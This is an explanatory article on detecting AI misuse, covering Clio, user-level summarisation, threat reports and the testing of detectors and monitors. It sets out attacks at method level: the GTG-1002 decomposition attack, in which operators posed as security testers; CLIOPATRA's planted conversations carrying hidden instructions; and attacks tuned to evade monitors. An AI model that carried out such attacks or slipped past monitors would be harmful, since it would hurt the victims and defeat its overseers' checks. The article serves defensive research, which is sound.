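1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details, but to be specific about anything harmful.
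2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ of 768 numbers.
3. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into $k$ clusters. It looks for the centres $c_1,\dots,c_k$ that make this sum as small as it can:

$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert e_i - c_j\rVert_2^2$$

4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart.
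5. The same model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. An analyst can start from a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

Analysts can colour the map by growth rate, language or the share of requests Claude refused, and look for clusters that stand out. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish $k$, because attackers could use it to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send before it formed its own cluster. At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, covering a service with 10 million conversations a day would cost about $4,900 daily.

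One Clio cluster contained requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, sent from many accounts. None of the conversations broke a rule, but investigators found the accounts were automated and coordinated, and banned them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical complex prompt to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups text by meaning, it detected several variations that simple text matching would have missed.

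To test how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of harmful conversations with 18 topics, it placed 84% correctly. These tests show that Clio handles large topics well, but not that it would surface a small one. The team says it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If 100 harmful conversations among 10 million cover several kinds of harm, they may never form a cluster.

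Analysts are more likely to find misuse if they narrow the sample first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to politics and voting, and ran Clio only on those. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic then removed was routine campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

Clio can also show where existing classifiers go wrong. A Claude model rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless text, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. Engineers can use these errors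 to decide which examples to add to the training data, but the comparison won't reveal harm that both the rating model and the classifiers miss.

### How private the summaries are

When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, four safeguards protect users' privacy. The model that summarizes conversations is instructed to omit private information, as is the model that describes clusters of them. Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and an auditing model removes any cluster description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor, also a prompted Claude model, was correct on 98% of a set of 1,237 examples.

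For misuse investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a cluster back to accounts. Otherwise, a cluster produced by one attacker would be filtered out, making enforcement impossible. The privacy tests therefore apply to the statistics Anthropic publishes and provide little evidence about privacy in its investigations, where users depend on access controls. Staff review conversations before acting, and Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

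Even the full set of safeguards can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, which they ran on invented medical conversations mixed with real chats on other subjects. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker writes a chat containing those details so that it lands in the same cluster as the target's, and hides instructions in it telling Clio's models to include the target's illness in the cluster's description. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker sends 49 copies, so that the cluster survives only if the target's conversation joins it.

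The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its high-confidence answers were almost always right. It worked on fewer targets when the sample was larger. In August 2026 Anthropic opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers, after an independent audit failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations. The attack also matters for investigations, because the models that write the summaries process a suspect's own words, and the suspect could use those words to try to make a harmful cluster sound harmless.

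Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, replace Clio's safeguards with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two collections of conversations, $x$ and $x'$, that differ by one conversation. A system $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in E] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the output would have been almost as likely if any one conversation had been left out. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding a conversation can multiply the probability of any output by at most about 2.7.

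URANIA adds random noise when it chooses cluster centres, counts the conversations in each cluster and picks keywords, which are the three steps where conversations influence the output. For each sampled conversation, a model selects up to five keywords from a fixed list, and URANIA adds noise to the totals. The model that writes the description receives only the most common keywords. A planted conversation can therefore shift a few counts, but its instructions never reach that model. The overall $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ values for the three steps.

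URANIA's privacy guarantee applies to a single conversation, so someone with 40 conversations in the sample gets much weaker protection. Its keyword lists have about 200 entries and may include no word for a new kind of misuse. The system is also designed to hide anything that depends on a single conversation. These limits make it better suited to publishing trends than to finding the accounts behind them.

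### Summarising one user's activity

Investigators use Clio to look across many users and hierarchical summarisation to examine one user in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic applied hierarchical summarisation to a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a web page might come from a developer testing a site or from a click farm that fakes clicks on advertisements for money, and investigators can tell which only from the pattern over many requests.

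A prompt and its response can together run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. A model first condenses each pair into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and any real-world effect. Hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then read them together and write a report on the user. The report breaks the activity down by type, assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusions.

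A human reviewer starts with the report. If the report points to a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is useful because the model selected the citations and may have included only the few that fit its conclusion.

The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not on the list. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

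Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, a report based on 300 summaries would contain about 12 inaccurate ones, so one alarming summary is not enough to decide a case. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on users highly reliable in practice, but they give no figures for them and no estimate of how much misuse the method missed.

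### What threat reports add

Some investigations end in a published threat report. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five state-linked hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI had closed their accounts. The groups mostly asked for help with ordinary work such as translation, debugging and background research. They would have been hard to identify from these requests alone, so it was important that Microsoft already tracked all five from their attacks elsewhere.

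Later reports have given researchers real behaviour to study, including the remote-job applications under false identities and the attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning discussed earlier. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas, including hacking, distillation, surveillance, fraud and weapons development.

The September report also undermines investigators' old habit of treating a sophisticated attack as a sign of government involvement. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes one operation, partly run by Chinese undergraduates, that used Claude to look for flaws in network equipment around the clock. The operation found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown vulnerabilities in a month. If students can work at that level, investigators need evidence other than sophistication to identify who is responsible.

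Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so readers can't calculate a base rate from them or conclude that a kind of misuse is rare because it doesn't appear.

### One case from detection to new safeguards

The most discussed case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

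The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and passed them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, which made the campaign a decomposition attack. The software kept track of progress between sessions, so the work could continue for days.

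The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic does not say which detector raised the alert or how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the extent of the operation, using Claude extensively to analyse the data. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning each account immediately limits the damage, but it can also alert the operators that they have been detected.

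Some of the evidence came from the pace of the requests and the amount of text exchanged. At its peak, the group made several requests a second, far faster than a person could type. Much more text went into Claude than came out, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen data. From such patterns, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

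A provider can measure every account's request rate and ratio of input to output without reading any text. A high value for either doesn't prove an attack, since a legitimate coding agent also sends requests quickly and takes in more text than it produces.

After the bans, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It did not publish test results for either, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner it would catch a similar campaign.

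#### The missing indicators

Security teams exchange indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder, such as a network address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The 2025 report contains none, and critics objected that other organisations therefore could not check their own networks for the group. They also questioned the 80–90% estimate because Anthropic did not explain how it divided the work into units it could count.

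Anthropic shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and some affected organisations, but everyone else received only a description. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use, so there may have been little distinctive malware to list, but addresses and account details would still have helped.

The September 2026 report partly addresses the criticism. For a Russian espionage operation, Anthropic names seven pieces of malware and an operator's online handle, includes a section of indicators of compromise, and refers to a Microsoft report on how the same group attacks hotel guests through WiFi. For a criminal associated with the ShinyHunters group, it gives aliases and a web domain. A company can search its records for these details, which it could not do with the 2025 report.

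Such indicators may not last long. The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt any detected malware until the products no longer caught it. Each rebuild changes the file's fingerprint. The group's method of tricking people into approving a sign-in is harder to replace, so a description of it may stay useful for longer. Other AI companies need different information, such as prompt templates and how accounts share payment details, like the information Anthropic has published about distillation campaigns.

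### A year of banned accounts

Single cases don't show which behaviour is common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified what each account did using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK divides attacks into tactics, which are goals such as stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems themselves, including prompt injection. An analyst might use ATLAS to record how someone jailbroke a model, and ATT&CK to record how they then used the model to attack a company.

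The team summarized each account's activity and matched the actions in each summary to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
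| Moving from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them so that one missing piece of evidence, such as an unknown victim, would not reduce the score to zero.

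Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used 30 techniques, the same number as many medium-risk accounts.

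Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous attackers better than breadth does. Orchestration means building software that lets a model link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human input. The evidence against breadth is a measurement across all 832 accounts, but the evidence for orchestration comes mainly from GTG-1002, because ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration and the team could not count it in the same way. The score also awards points for the model's contribution, so attackers who leave most of the work to the model tend to score highly. The strongest marker the team could count was moving between machines inside a network. The 54 accounts that did this averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

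A monitor therefore shouldn't rank accounts by the number of different attack techniques it detects. Anthropic has extended its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques linked with high scores, and is developing signals for long autonomous runs and for attack tools connected to a model.

#### What banned accounts leave out

Anthropic could study only the people it caught, and it dropped accounts that lacked enough detail to classify. If equal numbers of attackers used Claude to write malware and to move through networks, but monitors caught 40% of the first group and 4% of the second, there would be ten banned malware writers for every banned attacker in the second group. That is close to the ratio in the study. Nothing suggests that these are the true figures, but the data don't rule them out.

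The same problem affects the trend over time. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe attackers became more dangerous, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample may also over-represent Claude Code, which about 80% of the accounts misused, because a coding agent's tool calls leave a fuller record of an attack than a chat does.

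A provider that trains new classifiers only on cases like these will get better at catching people who resemble those it has already caught. Random samples of unflagged traffic, tips from victims and outside research can reveal other kinds of misuse.

### Research from outside the companies

Outsiders who can't read private conversations can study what people offer in public. OpenAI's GPT Store lists custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, that users build for particular purposes. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched the store for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored them, and people reviewed the results.

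The researchers found 2,051 GPTs, made by 1,634 builders, that openly broke OpenAI's rules in their names, descriptions or suggested prompts. That is about 0.27% of the collection, and a minimum, because other users can't see the builder's instructions to the model. The researchers also wrote a browser extension that sent the GPTs their own suggested prompts and recorded the resulting messages, including calls to outside software. About 80% of the GPTs used no tools. Those that called outside software were more likely to answer requests related to illegal activity.

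Some builders hid what they were doing, so Shen and colleagues also checked the web domains in GPTs against VirusTotal, which combines results from many security scanners. They found 50 malicious domains in 446 GPTs, some of which posed as legitimate services such as new trading platforms. A monitor that reads only such a GPT's description may miss the problem, but checking its domains against known phishing sites takes little computation.

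These GPTs had all passed OpenAI's review, so the study complements the data on banned accounts. It can't show how much harm the GPTs did or what people ask ChatGPT in private. The researchers reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI in September 2024, and two weeks later 1,316 of them were gone. They continued the crawl and saw five builders recreate GPTs that OpenAI had removed.

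## How detectors are tested, and what the scores mean

Investigators can't count the misuse their detectors miss, so researchers measure misses by running detectors on examples already labelled harmful or harmless. The score depends on how the researchers summarise the errors, how many examples they use and where those examples came from, so the same detector can score very well in one paper and poorly in another.

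### Scores that hide important errors

Accuracy, the share of examples a detector labels correctly, is a poor measure when harm is rare. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate.

F1 avoids that problem but changes with the share of harmful examples in the test set. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 94 out of 100 if half the examples are harmful, but 0.2 if 1 in 100,000 is harmful. F1 also combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, found one detector whose recall collapsed on code while its false-positive rate stayed low. Another kept its recall on code but raised many false alarms on legal text. A single F1 for unfamiliar subjects would not show that the first detector would let attacks through while the second would block customers.

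AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless conversations in the test set. It is the average recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and most of that range is irrelevant, since no provider would block 30% of harmless conversations. A detector that caught no misuse at false-positive rates up to 1%, but caught all of it at higher rates, would score 0.99.

Real detectors have the same problem in a milder form. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on jailbreaks that used other languages. An activation probe had an AUROC of 0.95 and Qwen3Guard had 0.92. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe missed 62% of the harmful responses and Qwen3Guard missed 39%.

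Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate is more useful, because it shows how much harm a monitor will catch for a tolerable number of false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting it separately for each family of attacks, because an average can hide a family that a detector almost entirely misses.

A single operating point can be noisy, so Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, use a compromise for their strongest classifiers. They average recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale:

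$$\text{logAUC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1}\text{recall}(10^{u})\,du$$

Here $\text{recall}(x)$ is the recall at a false-positive rate of $x$. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Rates below 0.1%, where Anthropic's production classifiers run, don't count.

A good calibration score can also mislead. A detector is well calibrated if, among texts it gives a 20% chance of being attacks, about 20% are. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that the usual calibration error, pooled over all traffic, can't put an upper limit on the danger from attacks that a detector confidently passes. If 1 in 100,000 texts is an attack and a detector gives every text a 0% chance of being one, its pooled error is only 0.001%, even though it misses every attack.

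### How many examples a low rate needs

Suppose a detector flags none of 6,000 harmless samples. If its true false-positive rate were 0.05%, the chance of that result would be

$$(1-0.0005)^{6000} \approx 5\%$$

so the true rate is probably lower than 0.05%. In general, $n$ harmless samples without a flag support a claim that the rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The monitor in the earlier example needed a false-positive rate of 1 in 111,000 for half its alerts to be correct. Showing that it had reached that rate would take about 333,000 harmless samples with no flags.

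Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is low. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures rare violations. They plan sample sizes with the approximation

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,\theta}{h^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the expected rate and $h$ is the margin of error. To estimate a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value, $\theta$ is 0.0005 and $h$ is 0.0001, which gives about 192,000 samples. Only about 96 of them would be flagged. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many samples.

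Recall is rarely that close to zero, so measuring it takes fewer examples. Catching 90 of 100 attacks puts the true recall between about 83% and 94%. All these figures assume independent samples, but the samples in test sets often aren't independent. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published attack set all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in their endings. They built a replacement with 850 different requests.

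On live traffic, the false-positive rate is easier to measure than the rate of missed attacks. Nearly all conversations are harmless, so reviewers need to check only the flagged ones, 96 in the example above. Missed attacks are among the other 191,904. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 10 million randomly sampled conversations to find 100 harmful ones.

Dobi and colleagues reduce this work by sampling high-risk content more often and then correcting for it. Applied to conversations, if the system draws conversation $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 otherwise, then $m$ draws give an estimate of the total number of harmful conversations:

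$$\hat H = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

In the estimate, a conversation that was ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. Pinterest has used a version of this method daily for more than a year, weighting each item by how many people see it. A provider could use the method to estimate both its base rate of misuse and a monitor's recall. It works less well for a new kind of misuse that existing classifiers score near zero, because it rarely samples such cases, and each one it does sample can greatly change the estimate.

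Mistakes in labelling matter more as harm becomes rarer. Pinterest labels its samples with a language model. If the labeller has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the measured rate is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

If the true rate is 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will produce a measured rate of 0.19%, almost double the true rate. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the same labeller would overstate it about a hundredfold. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and sends influential cases to experts when the measured rate jumps. Human labels aren't fully reliable either. The annotators who rated cases from 0 to 5 for *PreAct-Bench* had an average agreement of 0.469, where 1 is perfect.

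### Where the harmless examples come from

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of a particular collection of harmless text that it wrongly flags. The table shows what happened when researchers set a detector's threshold using one collection and ran the detector on another.

| Detector | Threshold set on | Flagged there | Flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, on four models | Dolly, a curated set of instructions | 5% | 11.6–27.2% of real users' prompts |
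| Anthropic's separate classifiers | WildChat, public chatbot conversations | 0.1% | 0.073% of production queries |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | WildChat | 0.1% | 0.038% of production queries |
| Iris | Difficult harmless agent traces | at most 5% | 0.56% of harmless coding sessions |

MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues chose its threshold using clean, well-formed instructions, and real users' prompts triggered it two to five times as often as intended. Resetting the threshold using real prompts controlled false positives better, but also showed that the detectors tested mostly missed some families of attack. Changing the reference prompts to catch more of one family could reduce detection of others.

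At Anthropic, by contrast, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds on public chats, and the classifiers then refused a smaller share of production traffic than of those chats. A public dataset can therefore make a detector look either better or worse than it will be in use.

Harmless cases that closely resemble misuse, such as the legitimate security work used to test Iris, show whom a monitor will wrongly flag but not how often. *PIDS-Bench* recommends reporting the false-positive rate on hard harmless cases beside the ordinary score, and treats its combined figure as a worst case. One detector in that test flagged 92% of harmless texts after the researchers added an opening that resembled an authoritative instruction.

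The data used to choose a threshold should also differ from the data used for the final test. Kramár and colleagues, who built Google's probes for cyberattack prompts, took their validation and test examples from different sources. They used long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks only in the test. This makes the scores worse but gives a better idea of how a detector will perform when traffic changes.

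In shadow deployment, the detector runs on traffic from the provider's own customers, so testers don't have to guess what harmless traffic looks like. Anthropic reported a flag rate of 0.05% for its production system. The flags weren't labelled, so some may have been correct, but because harmful traffic is so rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%.

A shadow deployment doesn't directly measure what the detector missed. It also doesn't show how users would react to refusals, such as by rephrasing and trying again. Timing can also affect the results. Anthropic's shadow deployment ran through December, when many students are on holiday, so questions about chemistry may have been less common than usual.

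### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set contains attacks that people collected without using the detector's decisions. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes their attacks in response. Defences that score well on fixed sets have often failed against adaptive attackers.

Fixed test sets are useful for comparing two versions of a detector or checking that an update hasn't made it worse, because the test stays the same. They are weak evidence of how well a detector would stop a determined attacker. Adaptive tests are more informative, but their results depend on the attackers' skill, time and information. For example, paid red-teamers attacked Anthropic's classifiers for more than a thousand hours, so those results aren't comparable to results from an afternoon of attempts on another detector.

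Aremu and colleagues designed activation watermarking to defend against adaptive attackers. They train the model so that its activations carry a signal set by a secret key. By contrast, anyone can download popular guard models such as Llama Guard and test attacks on a copy in private. Keeping a probe's weights secret may not prevent this, because someone who trains another probe on the same open model is likely to get a similar one.

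The provider uses the key to draw a random direction $w_\ell$ for each chosen layer $\ell$. At token $t$, the activations $h_t^\ell$ match these directions to the degree

$$c_t = \sum_\ell \frac{h_t^\ell\cdot w_\ell}{\lVert h_t^\ell\rVert\,\lVert w_\ell\rVert}$$

The provider then fine-tunes the model on labelled responses with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[\text{KL}_t - \lambda\, s\, u_t\, c_t\right]$$

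where $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Training therefore turns the activations towards the secret directions when the response is harmful and away from them otherwise. The term $\text{KL}_t$ penalises changes to the model's word predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the signal. The weight $u_t$ rises through the response, because harm usually becomes more explicit later on. In use, the monitor takes a weighted average of $c_t$ and flags the response if the average passes a threshold.

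The table gives the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate. Both columns use the same automated attack, but in the second the attackers also tuned it against a substitute for the monitor.

| Monitor | Not tuned against a monitor | Tuned against a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Activation probe | 75% | 93% |
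| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Tuned attacks succeeded 37% of the time against the watermark, compared with 79% against the next-best monitor. Tuning against four other keys at once gave attackers no clear advantage on a fifth key. But attackers can also use the untuned version, which the watermark missed 68% of the time. The next-best monitor missed 88% in its worse result, so the watermark's advantage is smaller when each monitor is judged by its worse result than when only tuned attacks are compared.

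Aremu and colleagues also assume that attackers never learn whether the monitor flagged them. That assumption fits silent monitoring followed by an investigation. They didn't test a system that visibly blocks responses and so reveals its decisions. Fine-tuning also slightly reduced the model's abilities, by up to 2.2 percentage points on a coding test. A provider would have to weigh that loss, which affects every customer, against better detection of the few who misuse the model.

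### Harms the monitor was not trained on

A monitor will encounter kinds of harm that its training data didn't cover. In May 2026, Martin and Roger tested how well training on one kind carries over to another. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a classification question with a single token, 1 or 0. They trained one model only on conversations in which users did or didn't seek help with hacking, then tested whether it could judge if an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested.

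Training on hacking examples improved AUROC by 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. Less similar training data helped less. Hacking examples also helped when some agent transcripts were available, even when they outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1. A provider with only a few examples of a new harm could therefore add data from a similar one. However, the AUROC result doesn't show how much recall carried over at the low false-positive rates a provider needs.

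The training also caused two failures that Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking. In overflowing, a model told to flag only cyberattacks began to flag chemical harms and misinformation too. In sticking, a model shown familiar hacking conversations and asked whether the user was French kept answering yes to the harmful ones. An operator who edited such a monitor's policy might see little change in its decisions.

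Training the model on general instructions afterwards largely fixed both problems but slightly reduced classification performance. The order mattered, since the classification data had much less effect when its roughly 3,000 tokens were shuffled in with 800 million others. Anyone buying or building a guard that accepts new policies can check for sticking by keeping the conversations the same and changing the question.

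### From test results to an argument about risk

A provider needs more than a good estimate of recall to decide whether its model is safe enough to release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends a five-step process for making that decision.

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
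2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence from red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, and have outsiders gather or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

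Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through this process for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In this one, the developer measures safeguards by how much they delay an attacker. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each person obtains after each hour of effort. Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds the time they would have lost to bans, as measured by a separate team.

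The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards make each stage take longer:

$$p_{\text{with}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

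where $r$ is the number of requests answered, $Q$ is how many a person would make per day, and $E(r)$ is the extra time spent evading the safeguards.

Suppose a project needs 100 answers, gets five a day, and has a 5% chance of success once it has them all. This takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 if evading them adds 40 days. Suppose also that there are ten attempts a year, and that half of the people would continue for 20 days but only a tenth would continue for 60. The safeguards then reduce expected successes from 0.25 a year to 0.05. The developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without the AI model and compares the result with its limit.

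Testing continues after release, and if the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer must fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example numbers, a jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A month would be far too slow for harms that attackers can cause within a few days or with a handful of answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

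Clymer and colleagues' example covers novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to state-sponsored groups like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Most of the model's inputs, including the number of attempts and people's patience, come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Better detector tests would improve the estimate of $E(r)$ but not those other inputs. The model is most useful for finding which assumptions a release decision depends on, so that people can argue about them directly.

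### What a detection paper must report

Before relying on a published detector, an engineer needs the following:

- recall for each kind of attack at a stated low false-positive rate, with the number of independent examples behind both figures
- the unit for each rate, such as a query, conversation, session or account
- the source of the harmless examples, with separate results for ordinary traffic and hard near-misses
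- the data used to set the threshold, and how it differs from the test data
- who or what labelled the examples, and how often the labellers agreed
- what adaptive attackers knew, what feedback they received and how long they tried
- results on harms, languages and input lengths that were absent from training
- for agents, whether the first flag came before the harm was done
- the computation and delay the detector adds

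## Running detection in a production system

Research tests use examples that someone has already collected, but a company running a detector has to collect its own, starting before it knows which attack it will face. If a researcher reports a new jailbreak on Friday, the company can find out who used it the previous Tuesday only if it kept its records from that day.

### What to record

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence that attacks leave in an application built on a language model. It divides the path from the user's prompt to the delivered response into eight stages. For each of 14 threats, the paper names the routes an attack can take, the stages where it appears and the fields that could reveal it. The table groups the fields most relevant to misuse by the record an engineer would store them in, and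 adds a row for the detectors.

| Record | Fields | What they help find |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Raw text, a version with unusual characters normalised, number of invisible characters, similarity to the account's refused prompts | Disguised words, repeated jailbreak attempts |
| Response | Text before and after redaction, result of a scan for personal data, whether the model refused | Leaks of private data |
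| Tool call | Tool, arguments, whose permissions it used, who approved it, whether anyone reversed it | Unauthorised actions |
| Tool result | Field names, data types, length, position in the prompt | Instructions hidden in data |
| Retrieved document | ID, source, search rank, date of last change, fingerprint of the passage, access decision | Planted documents, material the user has no right to see |
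| Agent's memory | Author of each entry, later responses that used it | False facts planted for later sessions |
| Account | Volume, variety and similarity of queries, volumes kept just under a limit | Model copying, slow probing |
| Detector | Version, score, threshold, action taken | Changes in the detector's behaviour |

Some of these signals are much stronger than others. If a tool returns a sentence where it should return "true" or "false", something is wrong. A document that keeps appearing in unrelated users' searches could be an attacker's, but it could also be a legitimate document that many people need, such as a returns policy. Zhang and colleagues propose the signals but don't measure how accurate each one is. An engineer can use their list to decide what to store, but should test any alert built on it.

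Every record also needs a shared session number and request number. Zhang and colleagues want investigators to be able to reconstruct an incident step by step and trace it to its cause. In the phishing trace discussed earlier, the email that sends out the stolen data could pass for a routine summary unless an investigator can connect it to the stolen password.

Logs can themselves leak sensitive data. In one example, a travel agent books a flight correctly, but the logging software stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. Engineers should mask such fields before they are written to disk and track the share that is masked, because a later update can break the masking without anyone noticing. They can also replace each card number with a code computed using a secret key, so that a monitor can detect ten accounts using the same card without having access to the number.

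### How long to keep records, and who can read them

Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The rule mainly affects businesses that had zero data retention arrangements, under which Anthropic stored nothing.

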